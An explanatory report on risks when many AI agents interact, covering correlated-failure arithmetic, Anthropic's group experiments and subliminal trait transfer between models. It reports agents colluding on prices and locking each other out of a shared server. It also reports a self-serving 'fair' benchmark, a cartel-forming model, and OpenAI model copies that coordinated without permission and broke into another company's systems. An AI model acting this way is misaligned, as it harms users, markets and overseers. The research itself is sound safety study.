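# Interaction risks among copies of one AI model and among agents from different developers

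## Two ways that groups of AI agents can go wrong

Interaction risk is the chance that AI agents will cause harm by acting on one another, or on something they share, in ways that testing each agent alone would not reveal. It matters more as companies and individuals use agents in the same codebases, markets and inboxes.

An agent is an AI model, usually a large language model (LLM) of the kind behind chatbots, that uses tools in a loop to act on someone's behalf. It plans a step, acts, observes the result and plans again. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, defines agents by this loop, which excludes a model that only answers a question. The harness is the software around the model that turns its outputs into actions and feeds the results back. An instance, or copy, is one running session of a model.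 Thousands of instances can share the same weights (the numbers, set during training, that govern how the model responds) while each has its own instructions and memory.

The developer is the company that trains the model. The deployer is the person or organisation that gives an agent its instructions, tools and permissions. If a bank builds a customer-service agent on an OpenAI model, OpenAI is the developer and the bank is the deployer. One company can be both.

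Interaction risk has two sources. In a single-model population, many instances of one model may behave alike and share the same flaws. In a mixed population, agents that run on rival developers' models may interact without any company having designed or tested the combination. A developer often lacks the conditions it needs to test its own copies, and a mixed population can often be simulated.

### Why a group can fail when each agent passes

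Reid and colleagues describe a contractor who asks a company chatbot for a flight to a conference in Sydney. The chatbot passes an accurate request to a booking agent but leaves out the departure city. The booking agent assumes that the contractor, like most of the company's travellers, is an executive leaving from head office, and buys a business-class seat from the wrong airport. Testing each agent separately would show that the chatbot relays requests faithfully and the booking agent books valid flights, but would miss the fault in the handover between them.

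In their other simple case, the agents exchange no messages. An organisation gives a team of agents a fixed daily allowance of calls to an online service, which one agent alone might never use up. Each agent does its job best by using the service freely, so the team exhausts the allowance long before it resets and every task stalls, even those of agents that made few calls.

Agents can also behave worse in a group than alone. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 12 tasks to a single instance of a model and then to a team of instances of the same model. Ten tasks called for a business proposal, in situations modelled on conduct that US federal agencies had punished, and two called for software. The teams met the business goals better but followed the developer's published behaviour rules less closely. With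 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, the lone agent scored 2.92 points higher for rule-following on a scale from 1 to 7. Excluding refusals, which lone agents gave more often and which earned top marks, reduced the gap to 2.27 points. The transcripts suggest that teams did worse because each agent worked on a narrow piece of the problem and lost sight of the wider constraint. When some agents refused to take part, the others stopped emailing them and carried on, which may also have contributed.

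An AI grader gave most of the scores, but human raters who marked 74 proposals blind found the same gap. Shen and colleagues do not claim that every model behaves this way. Because the model stayed the same, the comparison does show that the way the agents are organised can matter on its own.

Peer pressure can also make a group of agents go wrong. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026), agents that gave acceptable answers when questioned alone could settle as a group on the opposite position. Adding stubborn agents to a population of 50 pushed it past a tipping point, and the shift could persist after they were removed.

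Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) write in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents". They were writing about a single organisation that controls every agent it runs. Agents run by strangers or competitors add difficulties, but a group of agents can fail without them.

### How alike the agents are, and who can act

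The distinction between copies of one model and agents from different developers conflates two things: how similarly the agents behave and who can test or change them.

Sharing a model makes agents only partly similar. According to Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), agents differ in their context, the software around them and their underlying model. When all three match, agents tend to take very similar actions, good or bad. Two instances of the same model may diverge if they have different instructions and histories. Agents on different models can also converge, because models from different developers share some errors, as *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) documents. They can also converge by watching each other. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) shows mathematically that agents with no underlying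 similarities will still fail together if they defer to one another more under stress.

Control over a group of agents depends on the organisations that run them. The 2026 study by Reid and colleagues sorts deployments by the minimum set of shared rules that binds the agents: one organisation governs all of them, several organisations accept a common framework, or the agents meet on the open internet with no central authority. These categories do not depend on whose model the agents use. Reid and colleagues list reliance on one model as a risk both when a single organisation runs all the agents and when several organisations are involved.

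The people who can test agents may also not be the people who can change them. Only someone who holds a model's weights can retrain it, but a deployer can reorganise a team. *Aligning AI Teams* (2026) attributes part of the misbehaviour of Claude teams to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member leaves problems for others. Naming one agent as safety lead and giving the team a shared document of safety rules, which a deployer could do in an afternoon, restored the standard that the single agent had met. This may not work for other teams, since the result covers only Claude models, and Shen and colleagues found that simple review steps did not close the gap in their own teams.

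### Four arrangements

Crossing the number of models with the number of deployers gives four arrangements.

| Arrangement | Everyday example | Who could run the whole group as a test | Who could change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model, one deployer | A company help desk where copies of one model sort tickets, reset passwords and grant access | The company | The company (instructions, tools); the developer (weights) |
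| One model, many deployers | A traveller's assistant and a hotel's booking agent that happen to run on the same model | The developer, if it had both sides' instructions | The developer, for everyone at once; each deployer, for its own agent |
| Different models, one deployer | A firm that uses one developer's model to write code and another's to check it | The firm | The firm, which can also replace a model; each developer, for its own weights |
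| Different models, many deployers | Competing sellers' pricing agents in an online marketplace | The marketplace operator, with the sellers' help | Each seller and developer, for its own part; the operator, for the rules |

The help desk is the easiest to govern, but it can become harder to govern without its owner noticing. Reid and colleagues warn that a system built for human customers changes once a customer sends an agent. The company then shares the system with an agent it neither chose nor configured.

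When one model serves many deployers, their agents are very alike, but each deployer knows only about its own. The traveller and the hotel cannot tell that their agents share a model unless some agreement obliges each side to disclose it. Reid and colleagues expect such sharing to be common, because organisations buy from the same few commercial providers. The result would be an unplanned monoculture, meaning that many parties rely on the same model, or on models so alike that they fail together.

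AI Village, a public experiment that the non-profit Sage runs through its project AI Digest, puts agents from several companies under one operator. Each agent has a computer, an email account and a lasting memory, and the agents share files and a group chat. In mid-2025, four of them were organising an event when OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people. Asked to look it up, Claude Sonnet created an empty file with the list's name, and the other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. The four spent four days searching for it, although people repeatedly told them that there was no list. Mixing developers did not stop the error from spreading. However, the operator could see everything and intervene, and it eventually banned o3 after months of similar trouble. A mixture of agents from different developers can therefore be tested, at least when one operator assembles and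 monitors it.

The marketplace most closely fits the worry that nobody can simulate the mixture of agents. Large retailers already use systems that adjust prices many times a day in response to competitors' live prices. Each seller knows its own instructions, and each developer knows its own model. The marketplace operator sees the prices and sets the terms of trade, but it does not normally see how a seller's agent chose its price.

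### The arithmetic of failing together

Correlated failure means that failures occur together more often than they would if each agent failed independently. Suppose that each of n agents fails with probability p, and that the failures of any two agents have correlation ρ (the Greek letter rho), which is 0 when they are independent and 1 when they always coincide. The variance of a single agent's outcome, counted as 1 for failure and 0 for success, is p(1−p). The covariance of any two outcomes is ρp(1−p). The share of agents that fails is the average of n such outcomes, so its variance adds up n variances and n(n−1) covariances and divides the total by n². This simplifies to

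Variance of the share that fails = p(1−p)[ρ + (1−ρ)/n].

*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) uses a slightly different form of the same formula to show why a large panel of AI voters can still be unreliable. As n grows, the term divided by n shrinks towards zero, but the term with ρ alone stays. Adding agents therefore reduces the independent part of the risk but not the shared part.

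Take 1,000 agents, each with a 1% chance of failing on a given day. On average ten fail per day, whatever ρ is. The standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance and measures the typical distance from the average, changes a great deal:

- At ρ = 0 it is about 0.3 percentage points. Most days bring between four and sixteen failures, and a day with thirty or more comes less than once in a million days.
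- At ρ = 0.3 it is about 5.5 percentage points.
- At ρ = 1 it is about 10 percentage points. On 99 days in 100 nothing fails, and on the remaining day all 1,000 agents fail.

*Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) offers a convenient way to picture the middle case, in which all the agents share one outcome with probability ρ and otherwise each succeeds or fails independently. At ρ = 0.3, the agents succeed or fail independently on about 70 days in 100, and roughly ten fail on each of those days. On nearly all the other days none fails, but about once in 333 days they all do. Other patterns of dependence can have the same ρ with a smaller chance of total failure, because the correlation between pairs determines the spread in the number of failures but not the exact shape of its distribution.

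The same fact can be expressed as the number of independent agents that would give as much information as the group. This number is n/(1 + (n−1)ρ), a correction that *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) takes from the statistician Leslie Kish's 1965 work on clustered samples. At ρ = 0.3, a thousand agents give as much information as about 3.3 independent ones. A million would give hardly more, because the number can never exceed 1/ρ, as *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) proves for panels of AI judges. Real groups can be worse. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten forecasting agents on one model were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters.

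Whether any of this does harm depends on how losses grow with the number of failures. If each failure costs a fixed sum and somebody can always pay it, ten failures a day and a thousand failures every hundredth day cost the same in total. Clustered failures do more harm when losses rise faster than the number of failures, for instance because the staff who correct mistakes can handle only fifty a day, or because one agent's backup is another copy of the same model. Nagaraj and Lee, economists in the US Federal Reserve System, simulated the reserve that each agent would need to cover its losses in all but the worst 1% of cases. An agent needed $2,245 on its own, $153 in a fleet of 256 independent agents, and $782 in a fleet of 256 agents sharing one model. They chose the inputs for illustration, so the roughly fivefold difference between the fleets is not a forecast. The ρ term in the formula,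 though, is why the shared-model figure doesn't fall further.

A developer that tests instances one at a time, each in its own situation, can estimate p but learns nothing about ρ. The experiment by Shen and colleagues suggests that p can also change once the agents work together.

### What a test "in principle" requires

A developer could in principle test a group, but it would need the weights of every model involved, the instructions, the environment and the right number of agents.

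A developer has the weights of its own models. It can often buy access to a rival's model and observe the outputs, subject to contractual and practical obstacles, but it cannot inspect or retrain that model.

A developer cannot foresee all the instructions that even its own copies will receive. Deployers write the instructions and add tools, permissions and stored memories after release, and many keep their instructions confidential. The contractor's wrong flight came from one company's assumptions about who travels, which no laboratory would think to include in its tests. Anthropic expects agents to vary more in ordinary use than in its experiments because their contexts will differ. Tests with identical prompts may therefore overstate how alike the copies are, and may miss failures that only particular combinations of instructions produce.

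The environment includes whatever the agents share, such as a daily allowance, a file store or a market with real customers, and it changes as they act in it. Reid and colleagues point out that agents adapt to each other and that the links between them shift during deployment, so a faithful copy of the starting conditions can soon be out of date. Runs from the same starting point can also end differently, so a tester has to repeat each run many times.

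Testing large groups for total failure can take many sessions. With p = 1%, ρ = 0.3 and the all-or-independent reading, a tester would need about 1,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing one total failure, which is a million sessions if each run has 1,000 agents. If the common cause is simply that the same weights respond badly to the same input, running two copies side by side on each input reveals joint failures just as often and takes only about 2,000 sessions. The tester has to run the full group if failure spreads from agent to agent, or begins only after a certain number have changed course, as with the stubborn agents.

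Developers publish little evidence that they run such tests. In August 2026, Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* found only two exceptions in system cards, the documents developers publish about a model's abilities and safety. One was a set of basic group-capability tests for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, and the other was Vending Bench Arena, in which agents run competing vending businesses.

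The phrase "could test in principle" can thus cover anything from a developer that runs its own agents in its own systems to one that holds the weights and nothing else. The same questions separate these situations in a laboratory experiment, a pricing program or a market crash:

- How alike were the agents? Did they share weights, instructions or sources of information, and did they in fact act alike?
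- Who could have run them together beforehand, with the instructions, environment and numbers that mattered?
- Who could have changed them, by retraining a model, rewriting instructions or altering the rules of the place where they met?

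## Groups of identical agents in Anthropic's experiments of August 2026

In August 2026 Anthropic reported experiments on groups of three to 80 Claude agents. The agents in a group normally ran on the same version of Claude. Anthropic trains Claude and also supplied the harness, instructions and computers for these tests, so if a developer can test its own copies in practice, these experiments should show it.

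### Thirty agents and one name

In an early version of one experiment, a group of agents had to build a fantasy game together. Programmers who share code usually begin by opening a branch, a separate line of changes that they name themselves. Thirty agents running on the same model came online at the same time, and 18 of them named their branch "mvp-game-loop".

Other tasks gave the agents even more freedom. In a writing workshop with no guidance on subject, several agents in several runs titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When Anthropic asked a group of agents to each create something impressive, more than half built either a ray tracer (a program that draws images by simulating light) or a compiler that can compile itself. These agents could talk to one another, yet those with similar projects ran into similar failures.

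Anthropic calls such agents "low variance": with the same model, harness and context, they converge even when a great many choices are open.

The last part follows from how a language model works. The model gives each possible continuation a probability, and the software draws one at random. If option i has probability pᵢ, two copies agree with probability Σpᵢ², the sum of the squared probabilities. This depends mostly on the probability of the most likely option and hardly at all on the number of other options. If a model gives one name a 60% chance, an average of 18 out of 30 copies will choose it, and any two copies will agree at least 36% of the time, even if thousands of other names are possible.

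This can happen without communication, since each copy chooses independently. The copies' failures cluster because the option they favour is sometimes a bad one, and then most of them choose it at once. Anderson concludes that the model monitoring a group of agents should always differ from the agents' model and ideally come from a different family.

### Tests of the explanation outside Anthropic

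Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) measured this agreement directly in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*. They asked 16 language models and 301 people to name things such as a city, a colour or a month. Some only had to give a valid answer, some were rewarded for matching an unseen partner, and some were rewarded for differing from one. The table shows how often two answers agreed.

| Pair | Free choice | Rewarded for matching | Rewarded for differing |
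|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Two different models | 37% | 53% | 9% |
| Two copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |

Copies adjusted to the incentive, but they were much worse than people at differing from each other. This is a disadvantage when a group does best by spreading out, for instance over files to edit or times to use a busy service. Two different models agreed less often than two copies of one model, but more often than two people. Models varied widely. When rewarded for differing, copies of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed 12% of the time and copies of its Gemma 3 27B agreed 93% of the time. The data are from November 2025, so all these models are older than most of those in Anthropic's experiments.

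The behavior of newer models depends heavily on context. In *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) put four copies of a model in a group and asked each to decide, without communicating with the others, whether to take part in an activity. The group's loss was the square of the gap between the share that took part and a target of one third. Four agents that each took part independently with a probability of one third would have an average loss of 0.056.

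When each copy's prompt contained its own random identifier, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash did about that well. When all four prompts contained the same identifier, 91% of the Sol groups and 88% of the Gemini groups were unanimous, compared with about 20% expected if the copies chose independently. The average rate of taking part stayed the same, but the loss rose to 0.21 for Sol and 0.19 for Gemini, close to the 0.222 that perfect correlation would give and worse than if no copy had taken part.

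Sol groups whose prompts contained no identifier were unanimous 39% of the time, against an expected 33%, so identical prompts were not enough to cause this. Sol's choices depended on the identifier, so agents with the same identifier gave the same answer. A third model, GPT-6 Luna, depended less on the identifier and was unanimous in only 33% of groups that shared one.

Separate identifiers did not always help either. Many common kinds start with the time, so identifiers created in the same millisecond begin with the same digits, even though they differ later on. With identifiers like these, Sol and Gemini took part more than 90% of the time. A tester who checked only that each agent had its own identifier would have missed the problem, which lies in a detail of the deployer's software that the developer may never see.

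### When the same choice uses up something shared

In one experiment, the agents had to get jobs through a queue on a system with limited capacity. With no other way to coordinate, they set up background programs that requested a place about 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs.

*Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) explains why agents that reason alike do badly when they compete for limited capacity. Suppose N agents compete for C places and each independently turns up with probability C/N. On average C agents turn up, and the rate of overload is predictable. If the agents instead all reason in the same way from the same record of past crowding, they all turn up or all stay away.

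It is less clear how much of the collapse in Anthropic's queue happened because the agents were copies. Anthropic reports no run with a mixture of models, and any agent that gains from asking more often has a reason to do so, whatever its model. People also reload ticket websites repeatedly when seats are scarce. Copies probably make the rush more sudden, because they arrive at the same tactic at the same time.

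Timing also matters in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player can cooperate or defect. Defecting earns a higher reward in any single round, but players earn more if all cooperate than if all defect. Anthropic's agents could communicate. They settled on the same strategy and all defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their total rewards. Because they defected together, none of them gained what an agent gains by defecting while the others still cooperate.

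Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents can agree on rules for sharing a resource, and says its success would depend on the agents' instructions and on how readily the model collaborates. Its own results with forums are mixed. The agents that built ray tracers had a kind of forum. But when 45 agents with identical instructions and a shared forum searched 15 software projects for security flaws, they built their own tools and specialised in different kinds of flaw. The group running Claude Mythos Preview found 266 flaws. Agents that searched assigned parts of the code on their own found 21 with about a quarter of the computation, and only 12 flaws appeared on both lists. So copies that start out the same can come to behave differently once they have different histories and can see what the others are doing.

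### Sellers with and without a private channel

Communication did the most harm in a pricing game. Anthropic put three to eight agents in a Bertrand market, where buyers go to the cheapest seller. Every seller paid the same wholesale price and had the goal of maximising its own profit. Under these conditions, sellers should undercut one another until prices are close to cost.

With a private channel, the agents began to collude almost at once. In the first round one of them wrote that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. When Anthropic removed all direct channels, the agents matched each other's prices to the penny by reading the public listings. Anthropic also calls this collusion, though it would be tacit collusion, in which sellers keep prices above the competitive level without agreement or communication. Matching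 prices alone do not prove it, since sellers in fierce competition also end up at the same price, just above cost. The price level distinguishes the two cases, and Anthropic gives no figures for it.

Instructions can affect whether sellers collude. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar market in a university-led study, *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, with three sellers, a cost of 10 per item and ten rounds. The sellers could post public messages, and no prompt mentioned fixing prices. Huang and colleagues counted a run as collusion if prices rose steadily or stayed at 15 or more. This happened in one of five runs with a plain description of the game, in none of five when the prompt also advised the sellers to value long-term returns, and in three of five when it added a patient, reward-seeking personality.

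Five runs are too few to rank the prompts, but the results suggest that a few sentences in the prompt can change how often collusion appears. In a real market, each seller would write those sentences for itself. A developer that tested only the plain prompt might rarely or never see collusion.

### Pooling scattered facts

In some of Anthropic's experiments, the agents in a group had different information, and the risk was that they would fail to use it. Groups of four discussed and then voted on a choice between two options, such as two job candidates or two properties to buy. The facts all four agents held favoured the wrong option, but each agent also held facts the others lacked, and together these pointed to the right one. Psychologists call this a hidden profile, and human groups often fail at it because they talk mostly about what everyone already knows.

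A single agent that had all the facts was right nearly every time. Over 400 episodes per model, groups on Claude Mythos 5 reached a majority for the right option about 85% of the time, and groups on the other models did so between 17% and 36% of the time. If a majority means at least three of the four votes, agents voting at random would reach one for the right option 31% of the time, so most of the models did about as well as chance, or worse. In some groups the decisive facts never came up, and in others no agent pressed them once a consensus had formed.

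Simply making agents more willing to believe one another would also make them more likely to accept false reports. Anthropic also tested how an agent chose routes using reports from four scripted sources, one of which lied at a fixed rate. Mythos 5 stayed at about 85% accuracy at higher rates of lying, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%. An agent has to trust a lone colleague who has a decisive fact, but distrust a lone source that keeps contradicting the others. Testing only one of these skills could lead a developer to train away the other.

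### Three agents on one server

The most serious conflict came from incompatible instructions. Anthropic told three copies of a model to rewrite the same program, which ran on one server, each in a different programming language. None of the copies knew at first that the others existed. They used Claude Code, Anthropic's harness for programming, and had four hours. Anthropic based the experiment on behaviour it had observed in real use.

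With every model, the agents soon treated one another's changes as deliberate obstruction. They undid one another's work and interfered with one another's programs, and in many runs one agent locked the others out of the server. Nobody had asked them to do this. Each agent was carrying out an ordinary request and would have completed it competently if tested alone on its own server.

Anthropic ran 120 episodes per model and sorted them by whether they ended by force, with all but one agent giving up, in a truce, or not at all. With Mythos 5, 98% ended in a truce. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most episodes ended by force or never settled. In the better endings, agents worked out that the others had conflicting instructions, cleaned up the damage, left written apologies and asked for a human to step in.

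Truces were not always neutral. In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents agreed to test the three versions against each other and keep the fastest. The recorded reasoning of the agent working in the language Rust shows that it looked for measures that would seem fair but probably favour Rust. The losing agents then gave up what their users had asked for, under an agreement no user had approved. Anthropic counts such episodes as settled, but a user whose agent conceded might disagree.

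These three agents were identical except for one line of their instructions. Their requests were incompatible, and no change to the model's weights could fix that, although a better model may notice the conflict sooner. Whoever assigned the tasks could have prevented the conflict by checking whether another agent was already at work.

### Results that change with each version

The game-building experiment shows most clearly that newer models fail in different ways from older ones. Anthropic ran groups of 10 to 80 agents for 12 hours each on five versions of Claude. It counted how many pull requests (proposed changes to the shared code) each group opened and how many it merged into the finished program. With 80 agents, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 opened 876 and 980 pull requests but merged few, because the changes often conflicted and the agents abandoned them. Groups on Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview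 merged most of theirs, largely because each agent kept to its own files. Only groups on Sonnet 5 worked in shared files and still merged a high proportion of their pull requests. Giving the agents set roles, or making one of them chief executive, made little difference, and the games were poor in every case.

Opus 4.6 agents got in each other's way, while Opus 4.8 agents hardly worked together, so a developer that tested only one of these models could have drawn the wrong conclusion about Claude agents in general. More capable models do not always behave better. Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 agents often locked the others out of the server before agreeing on a truce, and Anthropic notes that capable models can take forceful action faster.

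Training choices can also change group behaviour. Anderson recounts that after Anthropic trained Claude to resist hostile agents and to run businesses, the model lied, formed cartels and refused refunds in a simulated market. Those behaviours disappeared when Anthropic left that training out of Opus 4.8. Anthropic could remove this group failure from every copy at once, but group tests need repeating whenever the training changes. Deployers upgrade at different times, so different versions of Claude will also meet each other. The server experiment did not test this, because all three agents always ran on the same version.

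The harness can matter as much as the model version. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin and colleagues, November 2026) describes a team of 1,000 copies that wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. The first attempts in an earlier project on the same theorem had failed because agents lost track of the state of the work. The new team had one lead, 999 helpers and a shared database in which agents claimed tasks and logged finished ones. Each agent also had its own virtual machine. When 100 agents shared a single machine, more than half of the runs had to stop or restart because memory, storage or processing power ran out, a problem that would not have appeared with ten agents.

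### How the number of agents changes the outcome

Group size can also change what a group decides. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) studied this with a naming game in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*. At each step, two agents drawn at random from a population each choose one of two words without seeing the other's choice. If the words match, both agents gain 100 points, and otherwise both lose 50. Each agent remembers its last five encounters. No agent is trying to make the whole population agree, but one word usually takes over.

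Running thousands of language models through such a game would be very expensive. But with two words and five remembered encounters, an agent can be in only 1,365 memory states. For each state, Flint and colleagues extracted the probability that the model would choose each word, then used these probabilities to simulate large populations. Direct runs with the models gave closely matching results. The four models were Qwen's QwQ-32B, Microsoft's Phi-4, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.1, and each population used only one of them.

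An agent's individual bias is its preference before it interacts with other agents. In groups of 24, interaction could strengthen that bias, create one, or reverse it. GPT-4o had no initial preference between "White" and "African", yet its groups settled on "African" in 60% of runs with three agents, 72% with ten, 98% with 100 and effectively all with 1,000. A single Llama agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay", a reversal that a test with five agents would have missed.

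In a small group, a few lucky early matches fill everyone's memory and settle the matter. In a large group luck averages out, and what counts is how agents typically respond to each possible history. Flint and colleagues describe this limit with an equation. Let xₖ be the share of agents in memory state k, and let Pₖ(i, j) be the chance that an agent in state i moves to state k after meeting an agent in state j. Then

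dxₖ/dt = −xₖ + Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢxⱼPₖ(i, j).

The first term counts agents that leave state k, and the second counts those that arrive. The equation has no randomness, so a given starting point always leads to the same end. Agreement on either word is often stable once reached, and the model's responses determine which word a large group drifts towards.

The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. Individually, the four models had nearly the same preference between "her" and "his", but groups of Qwen or Phi agents settled on "her", while groups of GPT-4o or Llama agents settled on "his". Results from copies of one developer's model are therefore weak evidence about copies of another's.

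The game is much simpler than real work. The agents choose between two words, any agent can meet any other, and "bias" means only a departure from the model's starting preference. The effect of size remained when agents could also give short reasons for their choices, but Flint and colleagues have not yet checked whether the reversals also remain. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* reports a similar result in a different setting, where the majority's influence stayed about the same or increased slightly as groups grew from 20 to 500 agents. This would make large groups at least as easy to push into a bad consensus as small ones.

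Anthropic's groups of up to 80 agents may be too small to show what thousands would do. Past the threshold, though, a large population is easier to predict than a small one, and anyone who can extract the model's probabilities can simulate it with little compute. This method works for a game with 1,365 states, but an agent that reads emails and edits files has far too many possible histories to list.

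### Could Anthropic examine this risk alone?

Researchers outside the developer can also test groups of copies of a released model. Ballestero, Ezaki, Huang, Flint and their colleagues all studied groups of copies of models that other organisations had trained. Anthropic's advantage is that it can test a model before release and retrain it afterwards.

It is more doubtful whether tests by Anthropic alone would be enough. Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to have more varied contexts and notes that they "presumably, won't all be Claudes". More variety should reduce failures like the one in which 18 agents picked the same name. It does little to prevent problems like those on the shared server, which came from the agents' different instructions. Sellers in a real market may also run on different companies' models, and Anthropic reports no experiment with such a mixture.

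Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied everyday cases in which each person has their own agent and the agents share something, such as a budget or a group food order. Their project was part of Anthropic's fellowship programme, but they also tested models from OpenAI and Alibaba. In all four simulated settings, the group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone. The problems and remedies varied considerably by model and setting. A designated leader and clear priorities helped agents that shared a budget. For food orders, preventing agents from ordering until they had read their messages helped. An organisation that runs the shared budget or the ordering service can apply such remedies without changing the model.

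A developer that can test groups of agents may still miss what they do. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), copies of an unreleased OpenAI model were supposed to work separately during internal evaluations in July 2026, but they coordinated without permission and broke into another company's systems. One OpenAI team had seen early signs in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not know what those signs meant.

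## Traits that pass only between models with a common origin

The agents in Anthropic's and OpenAI's groups influenced one another through things a person could read, such as forum posts and listed prices. A model can also acquire a trait from another model's output when the output shows no sign of that trait. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) named this effect in *Subliminal Learning*. It occurs when a model trains on data that another model wrote, which changes its weights. Reading another agent's message leaves an agent's weights unchanged, so evidence about training does not settle whether messages can pass on traits in this way.

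### Learning to like cats from lists of numbers

Cloud and colleagues used two copies of one model, a teacher and a student. They gave the teacher a system prompt (standing instructions that precede a conversation) that told it, for instance, to love owls. They asked it to continue lists of numbers and discarded every reply that contained anything other than numbers. They then fine-tuned the student (trained it further) on the remaining replies. The student never saw the system prompt, but afterwards it often named the owl as its favourite animal.

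*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, but for only four animals in Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5-7B.

*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-7B with a teacher that preferred cats. The original model named the cat in 3.1% of 2,000 answers, and the student trained on the teacher's numbers named it in 91.1%. A control student trained on numbers from a teacher without the preference named it in 2.9%, so fine-tuning on numbers did not produce the preference by itself.

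Kitkana and Arora (2026) note in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* that misaligned behaviour can pass between models in the same way as a harmless trait such as a liking for cats.

Cloud and colleagues also shuffled the teacher's numbers across its replies, which destroyed their order and sharply reduced the transfer in GPT-4.1 nano. But shuffling does not reliably clean data. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) generated sequences that matched the teacher's only in how often each number appeared. In small Pythia models, these sequences preserved 40% to 92% of the transfer.

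When the teacher and student came from different base models, the transfer largely failed. Cloud and colleagues offered a mathematical explanation.

### Why imitation carries the trait along

Let f(x; θ) denote the output of a network with weights θ on an input x. The teacher and the student start from the same weights, θ₀. The argument is easiest to follow with a single input and a student trained to reduce the squared difference between its output and the teacher's.

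1. The teacher acquires the trait. Let L be a loss, a number that falls as a network comes closer to having the trait. One small training step changes the teacher's weights by t = −ε∇L(θ₀), the direction in which L falls fastest. Here ε is a small positive number.
2. This change also affects the teacher's output on inputs that have nothing to do with the trait. On any input x, the output moves by about Jt, where J is the matrix that records how much each output changes with each weight.
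3. The student, still at θ₀, takes one small step to imitate the teacher on x. The gap between their outputs is Jt, and the step that closes it fastest is s = αJᵀJt, where α is another small positive number.
4. The two steps never point in opposing directions, because their dot product is s·t = α‖Jt‖², and a sum of squares cannot be negative.
5. The student's own trait loss therefore changes by about ∇L(θ₀)·s = −(α/ε)‖Jt‖², which is zero or less.

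Because the input x can be anything, a training step that moves the student towards the teacher's number lists also moves it towards the teacher's animal preferences, or at least not away from them.

If the student starts from different weights, the gap between the two outputs consists mostly of ordinary differences between separately trained networks, and the student's matrix is no longer J. The calculation no longer produces a sum of squares, so the student's step may lead towards the trait or away from it.

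The argument assumes that the two networks start from the same point, or close to it, and that each takes a single small training step, whereas real training takes many. It also assumes that the teacher acquired its trait through training, but the owl-loving teacher got its trait from a system prompt, with its weights unchanged. Finally, the argument rules out the student moving away from the trait but doesn't establish that it will move far towards it.

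### Testing the argument

Kitkana and Arora tested the single-step assumption on a small network that recognises handwritten digits. The network had ten outputs for the digits and three spare outputs with no meaning. The teacher trained on labelled digits. The student started from the same initial weights as the teacher and learned only to copy the teacher's three spare outputs on images of random noise. It then recognised 55% of real digits on average over 100 runs, compared with 10% for guessing.

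The imitation step pointed slightly towards better digit recognition on 78% of training steps. The average cosine similarity was only 0.0075, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. When Kitkana and Arora removed that small component from every step, the student copied the spare outputs just as well, but its accuracy on digits fell to 10%. In a similar network, Li and colleagues found that a student with the teacher's starting weights reached 75% accuracy, while one with different starting weights reached 9.5%.

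In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) explain how traits pass between language models when the teacher's trait comes from a system prompt. A steering vector is a fixed pattern that researchers add to a model's internal activity to push its behaviour in one direction. They found that the teacher's system prompt acts much like a steering vector, and that fine-tuning installs a closely aligned vector in the student. When they cancelled the vector inside the teacher but left the prompt in place, nearly all of the transfer disappeared.

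This also suggests why the effect is specific to a model. Different models represent the same concept with different internal directions. When Blank and colleagues steered the OLMo model with its own version of a trait, it became worse at predicting the numbers that a Qwen teacher with that trait had written. In a preliminary note, *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, Long and Paulo (2026) found that the numbers that shift a model's favourite animal differ between models, even those trained with the same recipe but different random seeds.

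### What gets through between different models

Later work has found some transfer between models with different origins. Tang and colleagues varied one shared property at a time in models small enough to train thousands of students. In the table, a student counts as a success if it gave the target animal a higher probability than every control student. The last column gives the typical rise in that probability among the successes only.

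| Teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Median rise among them (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, data in the same order | 16% | 1.9 |
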